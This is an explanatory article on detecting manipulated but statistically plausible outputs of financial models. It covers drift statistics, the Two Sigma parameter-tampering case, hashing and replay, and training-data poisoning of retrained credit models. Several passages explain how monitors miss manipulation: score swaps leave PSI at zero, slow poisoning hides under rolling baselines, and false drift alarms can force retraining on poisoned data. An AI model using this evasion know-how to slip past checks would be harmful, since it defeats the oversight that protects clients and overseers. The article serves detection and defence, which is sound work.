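# Detecting manipulated but statistically plausible outputs of financial AI

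## Why a manipulated output can look statistically normal

Banks, insurers and investment firms use statistical models, many of which learn from data, to score borrowers, flag suspicious payments, set prices and choose trades. Firms monitor these models mostly through summary statistics, such as how many applicants fall into each range of scores, how often high-scoring borrowers default, and how far either figure has moved since the model went into use. These statistics are good at detecting a model that has broken or become outdated, but much less good at detecting that someone has changed some of the outputs while keeping them within the usual range. Finding those changes takes other tests, which come from credit-risk statistics, computer security and auditing.

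Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score 600 or more, and one applicant scores 588. The loan officer re-enters her monthly expenses as somewhat lower than she stated, which raises her score to 604, and she gets the loan. The bank's dashboard shows monthly summary figures, including the number of applicants in each score band. Both scores fall in the 580 to 619 band, so that count stays the same. The number of approvals rises by one in several thousand. A score of 604 is ordinary, and no figure on the dashboard gives anyone a reason to open her file.

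*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) analysed almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that loan officers with volume-based incentives significantly manipulated ratings. They did so even when the ratings used only hard information, meaning figures that someone could in principle verify. The practice was widespread, and low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The incentives cut return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

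### What counts as manipulation

A manipulated output is one that someone has deliberately made different from what the approved model would give on truthful inputs. This includes the loan example, where the model worked as its builders intended but the inputs were false. An output is statistically plausible when it lies within the range and distribution that routine checks accept as normal, so a manipulated output that is also plausible is hard to detect.

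An unintentional error can leave the same statistical traces as manipulation. In a consent order, the CFPB (2025), the American consumer-finance regulator, found that a coding error had caused the credit bureau Equifax to send lenders inaccurate scores. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*, more than 600,000 consumers had scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Someone who wanted to lower those scores could have produced the same numbers. Statistics can show that scores are wrong, but an investigator needs access logs, code history and interviews to learn whether anyone changed them deliberately.

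Drift is change over time in a model's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and true outcomes, and most of it is not caused by manipulation. Michel (2009), in *Monitoring your new account acquisition decisions*, lists the usual causes for a lender: new marketing, a different mix of products, new prices, competitors and the economy. Under drift, the applicants change, but the approved model still gives its proper output for each one. An approved model is biased if it ranks a group lower than the group's repayment record warrants. Its output is then unfair, but it is still the approved model's output on truthful inputs. However, someone may manipulate a model to create bias, or manipulate a report to hide it.

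How someone can manipulate a financial model's output depends on which part of the system they have access to. Customers and insiders, such as loan officers, can alter the inputs. A data supplier can corrupt the records from which a model learns. A vendor, or an employee with the right password, can change the parameters, the stored numbers that turn inputs into a score. Whoever writes a language model's standing instructions can influence generation, the step at which it produces its answer. An audited firm controls the reporting, so it can leave the model alone and give the auditor a selected sample. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort seventeen types of attack by whether they occur during training and updating, deployment, or operation with monitoring. The attackers they describe often use legitimate channels, such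 as filing an application or making a payment, and the work they review includes manipulations that cause wrong or biased decisions without any immediate anomaly. They also warn that many of the defences in this literature have been tested only on simplified benchmarks, so success in an experiment is weak evidence that a defence would work in a bank.

### The routine checks and what they compare

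The population stability index, or PSI, is the usual measure of whether scores have moved. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes it as something of an industry standard. The bank divides the scores of a baseline group, usually the applicants on whom it built the model, into bands, often ten of them. It notes the share e of applicants in each band, and later it works out the share a that the same band holds now. Then

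PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

where the sum runs over all bands. A band whose share has not changed contributes zero. One that has grown or shrunk contributes a positive amount either way, since the two factors change sign together.

Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name "population stability index" and its familiar thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis. Below 0.10 the bank does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. These thresholds are conventions, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that practitioners apply them without considering how often they give a false alarm or miss a real change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives different thresholds, 0.02 and 0.10.

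The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the classical alternative. It adds up the shares from the lowest score upwards, once for the baseline and once for the current month, and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. Statisticians know how large a gap to expect by chance when scores are continuous. For banded scores, the expected gap depends on the baseline shares, so Potgieter and colleagues find the test of limited use there.

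Both measures can be calculated on the day the scores come out, but two other checks require data on who defaulted. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank borrowers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) had banks check whether ranking had become worse by subtracting the current AUC from the AUC at development and dividing the difference by the standard error.

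Calibration tests check whether predicted default rates match observed ones. The ECB prescribed a Jeffreys test for each rating grade. The bank takes the number of customers N in the grade and the number of defaults D, forms a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½, and calculates how much of it lies below the predicted default rate. A small value means that the prediction was too low. Because the test is one-sided, it does not detect manipulation that makes a grade's customers look riskier than they are.

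Behind the PSI stands a more general quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two probability distributions apart:

D(a‖e) = Σ a · ln(a / e)

Eaves (2024), in *Improving the resilience of machine learning in financial systems through synthetic data*, explains it through surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation. KL divergence is the extra surprisal, on average, when data come from one distribution and the observer expects another. It is not symmetric: D(a‖e) and D(e‖a) usually differ a little. Multiplying out one term of the PSI gives

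(a − e) · ln(a / e) = a · ln(a / e) + e · ln(e / a)

and summing over the bands gives PSI = D(a‖e) + D(e‖a). So the PSI is exactly the sum of the two KL divergences, and it is zero only when every band has the share it had before.

### Ten bands and ten thousand applicants

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and ten score bands, each with 10% of the baseline. Someone moves 1% of all applicants, 100 people, from the lowest band to the highest. The lowest band now holds 9% and the highest 11%, and the other eight contribute nothing:

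PSI = (0.09 − 0.10) · ln(0.9) + (0.11 − 0.10) · ln(1.1) ≈ 0.00105 + 0.00095 = 0.0020

The index is then only a fiftieth of 0.1, the lowest value that would prompt anyone to investigate, even though 100 of the bank's worst applicants now rank among its best. To raise the index to 0.1 this way, the manipulator would have to move about 6.5% of all applicants, which is nearly two thirds of the lowest band. Reaching the 0.25 threshold would require moving about 89% of that band.

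A more careful manipulator swaps the scores of 100 applicants in the lowest band with those of 100 applicants in the highest. Every band keeps the same share of applicants, so a equals e in each band and the PSI is exactly 0. Using more bands would not reveal the swap, because it only reorders the list of scores.

| Check | Information it needs | 100 applicants moved from lowest to highest band | 100 applicants exchange scores with 100 others |
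|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Current and baseline shares of each band | 0.002 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Running totals of the same shares | Largest gap 0.01 | No gap |
| AUC | Scores and later defaults | Can fall once defaults arrive | Can fall once defaults arrive |
| Calibration | Predicted and actual defaults per band | Can fail once defaults arrive | Can fail once defaults arrive |

A large exchange of scores would show up in default outcomes, but a small one might not. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 1% in the highest band and 20% in the lowest. The highest band has 1,000 members, so about 10 should default in a year. If a manipulator swaps the scores of 100 of them with those of 100 applicants in the lowest band, the expected number rises to about 29, and the Jeffreys test would clearly detect the excess. If the manipulator swaps only ten pairs, the expected number is about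 12. The p-value for 12 defaults is roughly 0.25, and it does not drop below 0.05 until there are 16. AUC also changes very little. Each defaulter has a weight of one divided by the total number of defaulters, so if the bank has 500 defaults and two are by applicants with swapped scores, those two can lower the AUC by at most 0.004.

### Why so little shows

PSI and Kolmogorov–Smirnov compare marginal distributions, which show how often each value of a variable occurs but not which customer or case received it. Manipulation usually has a beneficiary, so who got which score matters most, and these checks discard that information. Grouping scores into bands also hides changes within a band. For example, an applicant whose score goes from 588 to 604 can move from refusal to approval while staying in the same band.

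Some supervisory checks follow individual customers. The ECB's instructions include a migration matrix, which counts how many customers moved from each grade to each other grade over the year, and a count of overrides, which are manual changes to a rating on subjective grounds. Both are harder to satisfy than a PSI threshold. But the matrix compares each customer's grade with their grade a year earlier, so a false rating given at the first application has no earlier rating to be compared with. The override count misses false figures that an officer enters without recording them as overrides.

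Altered cases are also few, and chance moves the index by more than they do. If nothing at all has changed, two random samples of applicants still differ a little, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model*, set out how much. With B bands and samples of n and m applicants, the PSI behaves approximately like a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1/n + 1/m. Its average is therefore (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For ten bands and two samples of 1,000 that makes 0.018, nine times the trace left by moving 1% of applicants. (Their simulation reports this same 0.018 for two samples of 500, where their own formula gives 0.036; the smaller figure fits samples of 1,000.)

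Chance variation in PSI shrinks as a portfolio grows, but a fixed threshold can still hide a real change. With 100,000 applicants in each sample, chance produces a PSI of only about 0.0002, so a value of 0.002 is strong evidence that something has changed. A bank that acts only at 0.1 would ignore that evidence. Potgieter and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds raise too many alarms in small portfolios and can miss shifts by large numbers of people in retail portfolios of over a million borrowers. By the arithmetic above, 65,000 people in a million could move from the bottom band to the top before the index reached 0.1.

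The obvious fix is a threshold that depends on sample size, but real applicant pools always change a little, so a strict test rejects every month if the sample is big enough. Potgieter and colleagues therefore ask whether the current population resembles the old one, meaning that every band's share is within some tolerance δ of its baseline share. This makes sense for deciding when to rebuild a model, but it also lets manipulation go undetected if the changes stay within the tolerance. A bank that sets δ at one percentage point would accept the altered portfolio in the ten-band example.

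Tests for unusual individual values also perform poorly when the false values are ordinary. Eaves, in a brief for the US Office of Financial Research, built a detector for inconsistencies between backups of currency-trading data. He trained a model on data he knew to be consistent, then measured the surprisal of new records and watched for sudden changes. When he removed observations from different parts of the distributions in synthetic data for 29 currencies, the detector had difficulty if the missing observations came from the interior. An attack that makes prices swing more is easy to catch because it produces extreme values, but one that makes them swing less produces records that look more normal than before, which Eaves calls "unusually expected". His result does not carry over directly to credit scores, because the data were simulated and the task was comparing backups, but a manipulated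 score of 604 is hard to detect for the same reason.

True outcomes could settle many of these cases, but they are known only later. The ECB's validation tools use a one-year observation period, so a loan granted on a false score in March may not count as a default until the following spring. Where defaults are rare, the ECB's instructions allow banks to combine three years of data for the AUC test. Some outcomes are never observed, because an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejected has no repayment record with it. A manipulator can delay detection further by spreading the change over many months or tying it to a rare trigger in the input.

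### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the tester gives up conventional thresholds and uses the best statistical test there is. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit on what it costs. They consider tests that look at cases one after another, may stop at any moment, raise a false alarm with probability at most α, and are certain to catch a real change eventually. If the change turns the baseline shares e into the shares a, the average number of cases before such a test stops is at least

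ln(1/α) / D(a‖e)

In the ten-band example, D(a‖e) is about 0.0010. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, ln(20) is about 3.0, so the tester needs about 3,000 applicants. At a rate of 1%, the tester needs about 4,600.

A 1945 test by Abraham Wald comes as close to this limit as any test can when α is small, and how it works explains the formula. The tester starts with the number 1 and, for every new applicant, multiplies it by a/e for that applicant's band, which is 0.9 for the lowest band, 1.1 for the highest and 1 for all the others. She raises the alarm when the product reaches 1/α, here 20. If the shares have not changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If they have changed from e to a, the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the product, grows by the KL divergence D(a‖e) per applicant on average. At 0.0010 per applicant, it takes about 3,000 applicants to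 reach ln(20).

The speed of detection is roughly proportional to the square of the size of the change. A manipulator who moves 0.1% of applicants instead of 1% cuts the divergence to about a hundredth, and the tester then needs around 300,000 applicants to detect the change.

All of this assumes that the tester knows the baseline. Wald's test uses e in every multiplication, but a bank has only an estimate of it. With 1,000 past applicants, the estimate of a 10% share has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as the shift the tester is looking for. The baseline also moves for all of Michel's innocent reasons. Agrawal and colleagues also cover the case where the honest baseline could be any member of a set of distributions. The relevant divergence is then the smallest one between the altered distribution and any member of the set. Suppose natural drift alone could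 move up to half a percentage point of applicants from the lowest band to the highest. The relevant divergence falls to about 0.00025, and the number of applicants needed rises from 3,000 to 12,000. If natural drift could account for the full percentage point, the divergence is zero and no number of applicants is enough to detect the manipulation.

The theorem assumes that cases are independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution. Loan applicants don't meet this assumption, so the real requirement could well be higher. Even a perfectly known baseline does not help when scores are exchanged, because a equals e and the divergence is zero. A tester who looks only at how often each score occurs could wait forever without detecting the exchange.

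### A trusted reference

Reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing each output with a trusted reference instead of with other outputs. A trusted reference is a copy of the model, a dataset or a set of true outcomes that the suspected manipulator could not alter. In Eaves's experiment, the reference was training data known to be consistent.

A tester with a frozen copy of the approved model can draw past applicants at random, rescore them from their stored inputs and compare each person's two scores. If a fraction p of the outputs is false, a sample of n applicants misses all of them with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. Exchanging 100 scores for 100 others makes 200 of 10,000 outputs false, so p is 2%, and a sample of about 150 applicants has a 95% chance of including at least one. Moving 100 applicants up makes p 1%, which requires about 300 applicants for the same chance, a tenth of what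 the best test on band shares would need. Drift doesn't affect the comparison, since both scores belong to the same person on the same day. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single unexplained mismatch is enough to start an investigation.

The reference has to come from before the point of interference, or from a source the interference could not affect. A frozen copy of the model cannot detect the loan officer's manipulation, because it receives the same false expenses and returns the same 604. To catch that, the bank needs the applicant's account statements from a source the officer cannot edit. If a data supplier corrupted the records before the bank approved the model, the working model and the copy agree on every case, and the tester needs clean data or true outcomes to find the fault. A copy is also of little use when the people who can change the working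 model can change the copy too.

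## Changed parameters in trading models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that manages about $60 billion and trades stocks and other securities using forecasts from computer models. According to American authorities, a researcher there named Jian Wu secretly changed the parameters of at least 14 of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. The firm had already approved the models and was trading on them. It did not notice the changes until 2023, and in the meantime it came to rely more on the altered models.

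### What is settled and what is alleged

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, acted against the firm first. According to its January 2025 order, employees were already warning in March 2019 about open access to the database that held model parameters. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports the SEC's findings that numerous employees had unfettered access to the database and that the firm waited four years to address the problem. Someone with that access could change a live model without having it approved again. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

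The order found that the changes made some funds more than $400 million better off and others about $165 million worse off. The firm voluntarily repaid the $165 million. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023), which broke much of the story, gave the figures as $450 million in gains and $170 million in losses. The funds that gained included some in which Two Sigma's executives and employees invest, while clients bore most of the losses. The altered models made money overall, so a manager who watched only the firm's total profit would have had no reason to object.

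The cases against Wu himself date from September 2025 and consist of allegations. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that he presented his models as sources of unique forecasts, although his changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The criminal charges are wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that he tested models on datasets that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and that after the firm uncovered his tampering, he changed the parameters again to hide it.

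Wu's alleged motive was higher pay. He earned $2.8 million in 2021, by his own account, and about $23.5 million in 2022. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of his performance grants for the two years but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court petition, he blamed what he called the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Zuckerman and Chung also quote a person close to the situation who said Wu had changed the models' calibration but not the models themselves. Aaron Brown, a quantitative finance veteran with no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

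A court disposed of Wu's lawsuit against the firm in 2024, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). He appears to have left his Manhattan apartment that year, and prosecutors now want him to forfeit it. They described him as a fugitive when they announced the indictment. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* noted that the allegations were unproven.

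The argument about calibration matters for detection because nobody can tell whether an output departs from the approved model without knowing what the firm approved. If the firm approved the code but left the parameter values to the researcher, a researcher who changed them did not depart from the approved model, however much the forecasts moved. If the firm approved the values too, every unapproved edit was a departure. A firm that has never decided what its approval covers can detect a change without being able to tell whether it was a violation.

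### How a copied forecast can pass as a new one

Two Sigma required new models to make unique predictions that complemented those of its existing models. Stempel reports that the firm used Wu's models more because it believed they were sufficiently different. One way to enforce such a requirement is to subtract from a new model's forecast the part that existing models already supply. A decorrelation parameter controls how much to subtract.

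The formulas that follow are an illustration, not Two Sigma's own. Let m be the forecast of an established model and f the raw forecast of a new one, both scaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let r be the correlation between them. The firm uses

f − c·r·m

where c is the decorrelation parameter. With c = 1 the subtraction removes the whole overlap, and with c = 0 it removes none. Suppose the raw forecasts are nearly the same, with r = 0.9. Setting c to 0.95 leaves a forecast whose correlation with m is about 0.1. Lowering c to 0.85 raises that correlation to about 0.3, and lowering it to 0 restores the full 0.9.

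After the firm rescales the result to a standard deviation of one, the forecast is

s = ρm + √(1 − ρ²)·e

where ρ is the correlation that remains and e is the part of the new forecast that m does not contain. Assume that m and e are independent and normally distributed. The variance of s is then ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1 for every value of ρ, and s always has the same bell curve. A distribution check on s, such as the PSI, would see only chance variation while ρ went from 0.1 to 0.9. This is the same blind spot that hides an exchange of credit scores.

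The change can also make the model look better. According to Investment Executive, the SEC alleges that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to believe his models were producing substantially more "alpha not captured by the firm's other models". Alpha is return beyond what a firm could have had from the general market or from strategies it already runs. To see how copying can look like alpha, suppose the established forecast m has a correlation of 0.05 with the returns that follow, which is weak but useful over many trades, and the new part e has a correlation of only 0.01. The correlation of s with returns is then

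0.05·ρ + 0.01·√(1 − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.1, this comes to about 0.015. Raising ρ to 0.3 increases it to about 0.025. The model seems to have improved by nearly two thirds, but all of the improvement comes from m, which the firm already had.

Suppose the firm measures the model's unique contribution by deducting the overlap it found at approval, when ρ was 0.1. It deducts 0.005 and credits the model with about 0.020. The true figure is 0.0095, slightly less than before somebody changed ρ. The firm overstates the contribution because it still uses the old value of ρ.

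Clients can lose money this way even if m is a good model. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, and the same illustration suggests how. Suppose the firm adds up 15 forecasts, one from the established model m and 14 from models that each overlap with m by ρ and have their own independent new part. The established forecast accounts for about 29% of the variance of the sum when ρ is 0.1, and about 68% when ρ is 0.3. At 0.3, a portfolio that the firm thinks it has spread over 15 sources of information depends mostly on one, so it does very well or badly depending on whether m is right.

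The standard deviation of the sum also rises by about 42%, a change that isn't visible in any single forecast. With a known baseline, an ordinary test of variance would have an 80% chance of detecting this rise from about 31 independent observations. So a firm that monitors the distribution of each model's forecasts should monitor the combined forecast too. The check fails if the firm routinely rescales the combined forecast to keep its risk constant, because rescaling removes the rise.

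### Correlation between models

Correlation also brought the changes to light. Authorities told Stempel that the scheme began to unravel in 2023, when employees noticed higher-than-expected correlations between Wu's models and others, and the firm began to investigate. Writing two years before Stempel, Zuckerman and Chung similarly reported that top executives learned of the changes through unexpected correlations in the summer of 2023. The investigation then led to Wu.

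A firm can turn that observation into a routine test. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts a correlation r into

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent observations, the estimate of z is roughly normal and has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, z goes from 0.100 to 0.310. A two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs

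n ≈ 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.209)² ≈ 182

The requirement depends heavily on how far the correlation rises and on what the tester knows beforehand.

| Situation | Independent observations needed |
|---|---|
| Rise from 0.1 to 0.2, baseline known | About 750 |
| Rise from 0.1 to 0.3, baseline known | About 182 |
| Rise from 0.1 to 0.5, baseline known | About 42 |
| Rise from 0.1 to 0.3, baseline estimated from an equal number of past observations | About 362 before and 362 after |
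| Rise from 0.1 to 0.3, one pair among all pairs of 100 models | About 635 |

The last row adjusts for the number of comparisons. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 250 false alarms if nothing had changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the tester needs much stronger evidence for each pair.

At one observation per trading day, 182 observations take almost nine months, and the alleged changes lasted about 21 months, or some 440 trading days. However, forecasts from one day to the next are seldom independent. If each model's forecast for a stock has a correlation of 0.9 with its own forecast of the day before, the tester needs roughly nine and a half times as many days, or nearly seven years. Firms of this kind collect observations faster because they forecast many securities at once. A thousand stocks give a thousand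 pairs of forecasts every day, although these aren't independent either, since stocks in the same industry tend to move together. The effective number of observations lies somewhere between the number of days and the number of forecasts, and the firm has to estimate it from its own history.

Models that haven't been manipulated can also become more correlated. Two models that use different data may produce more similar outputs in a market panic, when the same news drives every price. A tester can account for this by comparing the suspect pair with other pairs over the same days. If the correlations rise for all pairs, the market is a more likely cause than manipulation.

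Pairwise tests are also weak at detecting a forecast built from small parts of many models. If half the variance of a new forecast comes from an equal mix of 25 independent existing forecasts, its correlation with each is only about 0.14, which might well fall within the firm's limits. A regression on all 25 at once would show that they explain half its variance. That regression is the better routine test for uniqueness, though it needs a long record when there are many models.

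If the researcher who altered the models could also edit the stored forecasts, the correlations the tester calculates would be false, and probably reassuring. But the forecasts lead to real trades, and outside brokers and custodians keep records of those trades that the researcher cannot change. Any difference between the portfolio implied by the stored forecasts and the one in the brokers' records would need to be explained. Because trades reflect the combined forecast, they would show that something was wrong before they showed which model was responsible.

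### Fingerprints of approved parameters

The correlation test infers a change from its effects, but a firm can also detect the change directly with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string. If anyone changes one digit in the file, say a decorrelation parameter from 0.95 to 0.85, the string is entirely different, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string. The firm calculates and stores the hash of the parameters on the day it approves a model. Every time the trading system loads the model, it recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.

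Comparing a model's fingerprint with the approved one requires no statistical sample, because a single mismatch proves that the parameters differ from the approved ones, however slightly. If Two Sigma had kept fingerprints of all 14 models out of Wu's reach and checked them at every load, the first alleged change would have raised an alarm in November 2021 instead of the summer of 2023.

Checking hashes would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alarm. A hash shows that a file has changed, but not how much or why, so a routine recalibration and a fraud raise the same alarm. If researchers often changed their models without approval, as Wu said, the checks would have produced so many mismatches that staff would soon have learned to ignore them. The firm has to sort out its approval rules first. It can then have the system block any parameters without a matching approval, so that staff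 don't have to judge each mismatch.

The comparison has to cover everything the forecast depends on. Two Sigma's models consist of thousands of lines of code that take in many kinds of data, and a forecast can change because someone edited the code or redirected an input, even if the parameter file stayed the same. The comparison also has to run often, because a weekly check would miss a change that someone made on Tuesday and reversed on Thursday. If prosecutors are right about the last round of changes in 2023, an investigator who looked only at the current parameters would have found values that somebody had set to mislead.

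A stored hash can't reveal a parameter change if the person who makes the change can also replace the hash, because the new hash will match the new parameters. A table of hashes in the same open database would therefore not have helped in the case the SEC's order describes. The hashes belong in a system that researchers can read but not write to, where each new entry carries the approver's digital signature and nobody can delete old entries. To change parameters undetected, an insider would then need the approver's signing key or the approver's help.

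### Replaying the approved version

With a replay, the firm can measure what a change did. It runs a frozen copy of the approved version on the inputs that the live model received on a given day and compares the forecasts. In the illustration, the approved version has ρ = 0.1 and the altered one has ρ = 0.3, with the same m and e going into both. The correlation between the two versions' forecasts is

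0.1 · 0.3 + √(1 − 0.01) · √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.98

so on a chart they would look almost identical. Yet they differ on practically every security, typically by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is far more than rounding could explain. One replayed forecast will usually be enough, unless the model has some randomness in it. The correlation test needed 182 observations for the same change because it had to separate the shift in ρ from random variation in m and e. In a replay both versions receive the same m and e, and that variation drops out of the comparison.

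Replay can establish whether the forecasts changed, but it can only estimate how much each client gained or lost, which repayment depends on. The figures of $400 million and $165 million compare what the funds earned with what they would have earned without the changes. To make this comparison, a firm has to estimate what the approved models would have forecast and then which trades would have followed. The second estimate is less certain because different trades would have moved prices differently, and each day's portfolio depends on what the firm bought the day before.

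The practical difficulty is keeping the original inputs. Data suppliers correct old records and companies restate their accounts, so rerunning a model on today's version of last year's data may produce different forecasts even if nobody tampered with the model. The firm must save the inputs as they stood when it made each forecast. It must also save random seeds and software versions, or else measure how much the results vary between runs of an unaltered model and allow for that.

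An insider could defeat a replay by altering the approved copy of the model to match the live one, or by altering the saved inputs. To detect changes to the approved copy, the firm can hash it and keep the hash out of the insider's reach. Saved inputs are harder to protect because new ones arrive every day, so the firm has to hash each day's file as it comes in, before any researcher can touch it. If the data supplier keeps a second copy, the tester can also compare the saved inputs against that.

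Prosecutors also allege the use of misleading test data before approval, which none of these comparisons with the approved version would detect. If a model is approved on the basis of misleading tests, its fingerprint still matches and its replay still agrees, because the approved version is itself the problem. Normally the problem shows up after release, when the model's live results fall short of its test results. A later change that copies a successful model can hide the shortfall by raising the live results towards the test results. A firm can guard against both by having someone other than the model's author choose the test data, and by keeping the approved version making forecasts after release, whether or not anyone trades on them. If those forecasts do much worse than the tests did while the live model does well, the live model is no longer the one the firm approved, and the original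 tests need to be re-examined.

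## Drift monitoring of a model that learns from poisoned data

At Two Sigma, a parameter value that nobody had approved was evidence of a problem. That reasoning fails for a model that a firm retrains regularly, because every retraining changes the parameters and most of the scores. Firms often retrain fraud models regularly because fraudsters keep changing their methods. Each retraining requires new data, and the firm rarely produces all of it.

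Suppose a lender retrains its credit model every month. Some applicants come through a broker, who also collects their repayments and reports them to the lender. If the broker reports false repayment records, the model gradually learns to treat a certain kind of weak applicant as a good risk. This is poisoning, the corruption of the data a model learns from. Zeng and colleagues list manipulation through incremental retraining among the attacks that gradually shift the decision boundaries of credit and fraud models. The broker doesn't need to change the model's code, and the applicants who benefit can fill in their forms truthfully.

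### Three kinds of drift

Lenders usually use drift monitoring to detect changes in a model's data. The literature classifies drift by which probability changes. Here, X is an applicant's details and Y is the outcome, either repayment or default.

Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of applicants. A lender that starts advertising to students gets younger applicants with shorter credit histories, but each kind of applicant repays as often as before. Label drift is a change in P(Y), the overall default rate, such as a rise from 3% to 5% in a recession that leaves the profile of a typical defaulter unchanged. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the expected outcome for a given applicant. When variable mortgage rates rise, a borrower is more likely to default than one with the same income and debt was last year. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*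 (2026) points out that concept drift can invalidate the model's decision boundary without changing the observed distribution of the data.

False repayment records look like concept drift. In the training data, weak applicants seem to have started repaying, and the retrained model adapts to that even though real borrowers haven't changed. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), existing methods classify drift by statistical discrepancies or by signals from the model, without distinguishing between changes in the mechanism that generates the data. So a lender can't tell from a drift alarm whether the cause is a recession or false records from a dishonest broker.

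### What the monitors measure

The baseline for the PSI can be fixed or rolling. A fixed baseline keeps the band shares from one chosen date, and a rolling baseline uses those from the previous month or the last few months. The baseline is usually the applicants on whom the bank built the model, so it stays fixed for a scorecard that the bank uses for years. A lender that retrains monthly builds its model on new applicants each time, so the same definition gives it a rolling baseline without anyone deciding to use one.

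Other monitors track the model's errors, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls these the most widely studied and applied kind. A classic example is the Drift Detection Method (DDM). Each time a true outcome arrives, DDM updates the error rate p over the n cases so far and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It also keeps the lowest values recorded, p_min and s_min. In the version documented in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, it issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

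Suppose a fraud model has been wrong on 4% of its first 10,000 cases, its lowest error rate so far, which makes s about 0.002. If it is then wrong on 6% of new cases, DDM will give a warning after about 1,100 of them and signal drift after about 2,500.

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe how the system starts storing recent cases at a drift warning, trains a new model on them, and switches to that model at the drift signal. An adversary who can set off a false alarm can therefore make the system replace the old model with one trained on recent data, including the adversary's own.

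DDM also relies on outcomes being recorded correctly. It counts an error when a prediction differs from the recorded outcome. If the broker supplies false outcomes and the model learns them, its predictions will match those outcomes, and the measured error rate can fall while the real one rises.

Adaptive Windowing, or ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values, such as a model's errors, and varies its length. It splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part; otherwise the window keeps growing. A long window lets ADWIN find slow changes that a comparison with last month would miss. But each time it finds a change, it discards the data that showed what was normal before.

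Outcomes often arrive too late for either method. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. A firm that retrains monthly has replaced the model about four times by then. In the meantime, it can estimate performance from the model's own probabilities, a method called confidence-based performance estimation. If 1,000 approved borrowers have an average predicted default probability of 3%, the firm would estimate 30 defaults and 970 correct approvals.

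The performance estimate is only as accurate as the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose poisoning has taught the model to assign a 1% default probability to 100 borrowers whose true rate is 20%. The method predicts one default among them, but about 20 will occur. The poisoning has raised the model's estimated performance. Solozobov describes the same weakness under ordinary concept drift, where these estimates are typically too high just when the firm needs them.

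### A slow shift against two baselines

In a hypothetical example, ten score bands each start with 10% of applicants. Every month, retraining on the broker's records moves 0.5% of all applicants from the lowest band to the highest, and nothing else changes.

| Month | Lowest band | Highest band | PSI against previous month | PSI against original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
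| 3 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 7.0% | 13.0% | 0.0005 | 0.019 |
| 12 | 4.0% | 16.0% | 0.0007 | 0.083 |
| 13 | 3.5% | 16.5% | 0.0008 | 0.101 |

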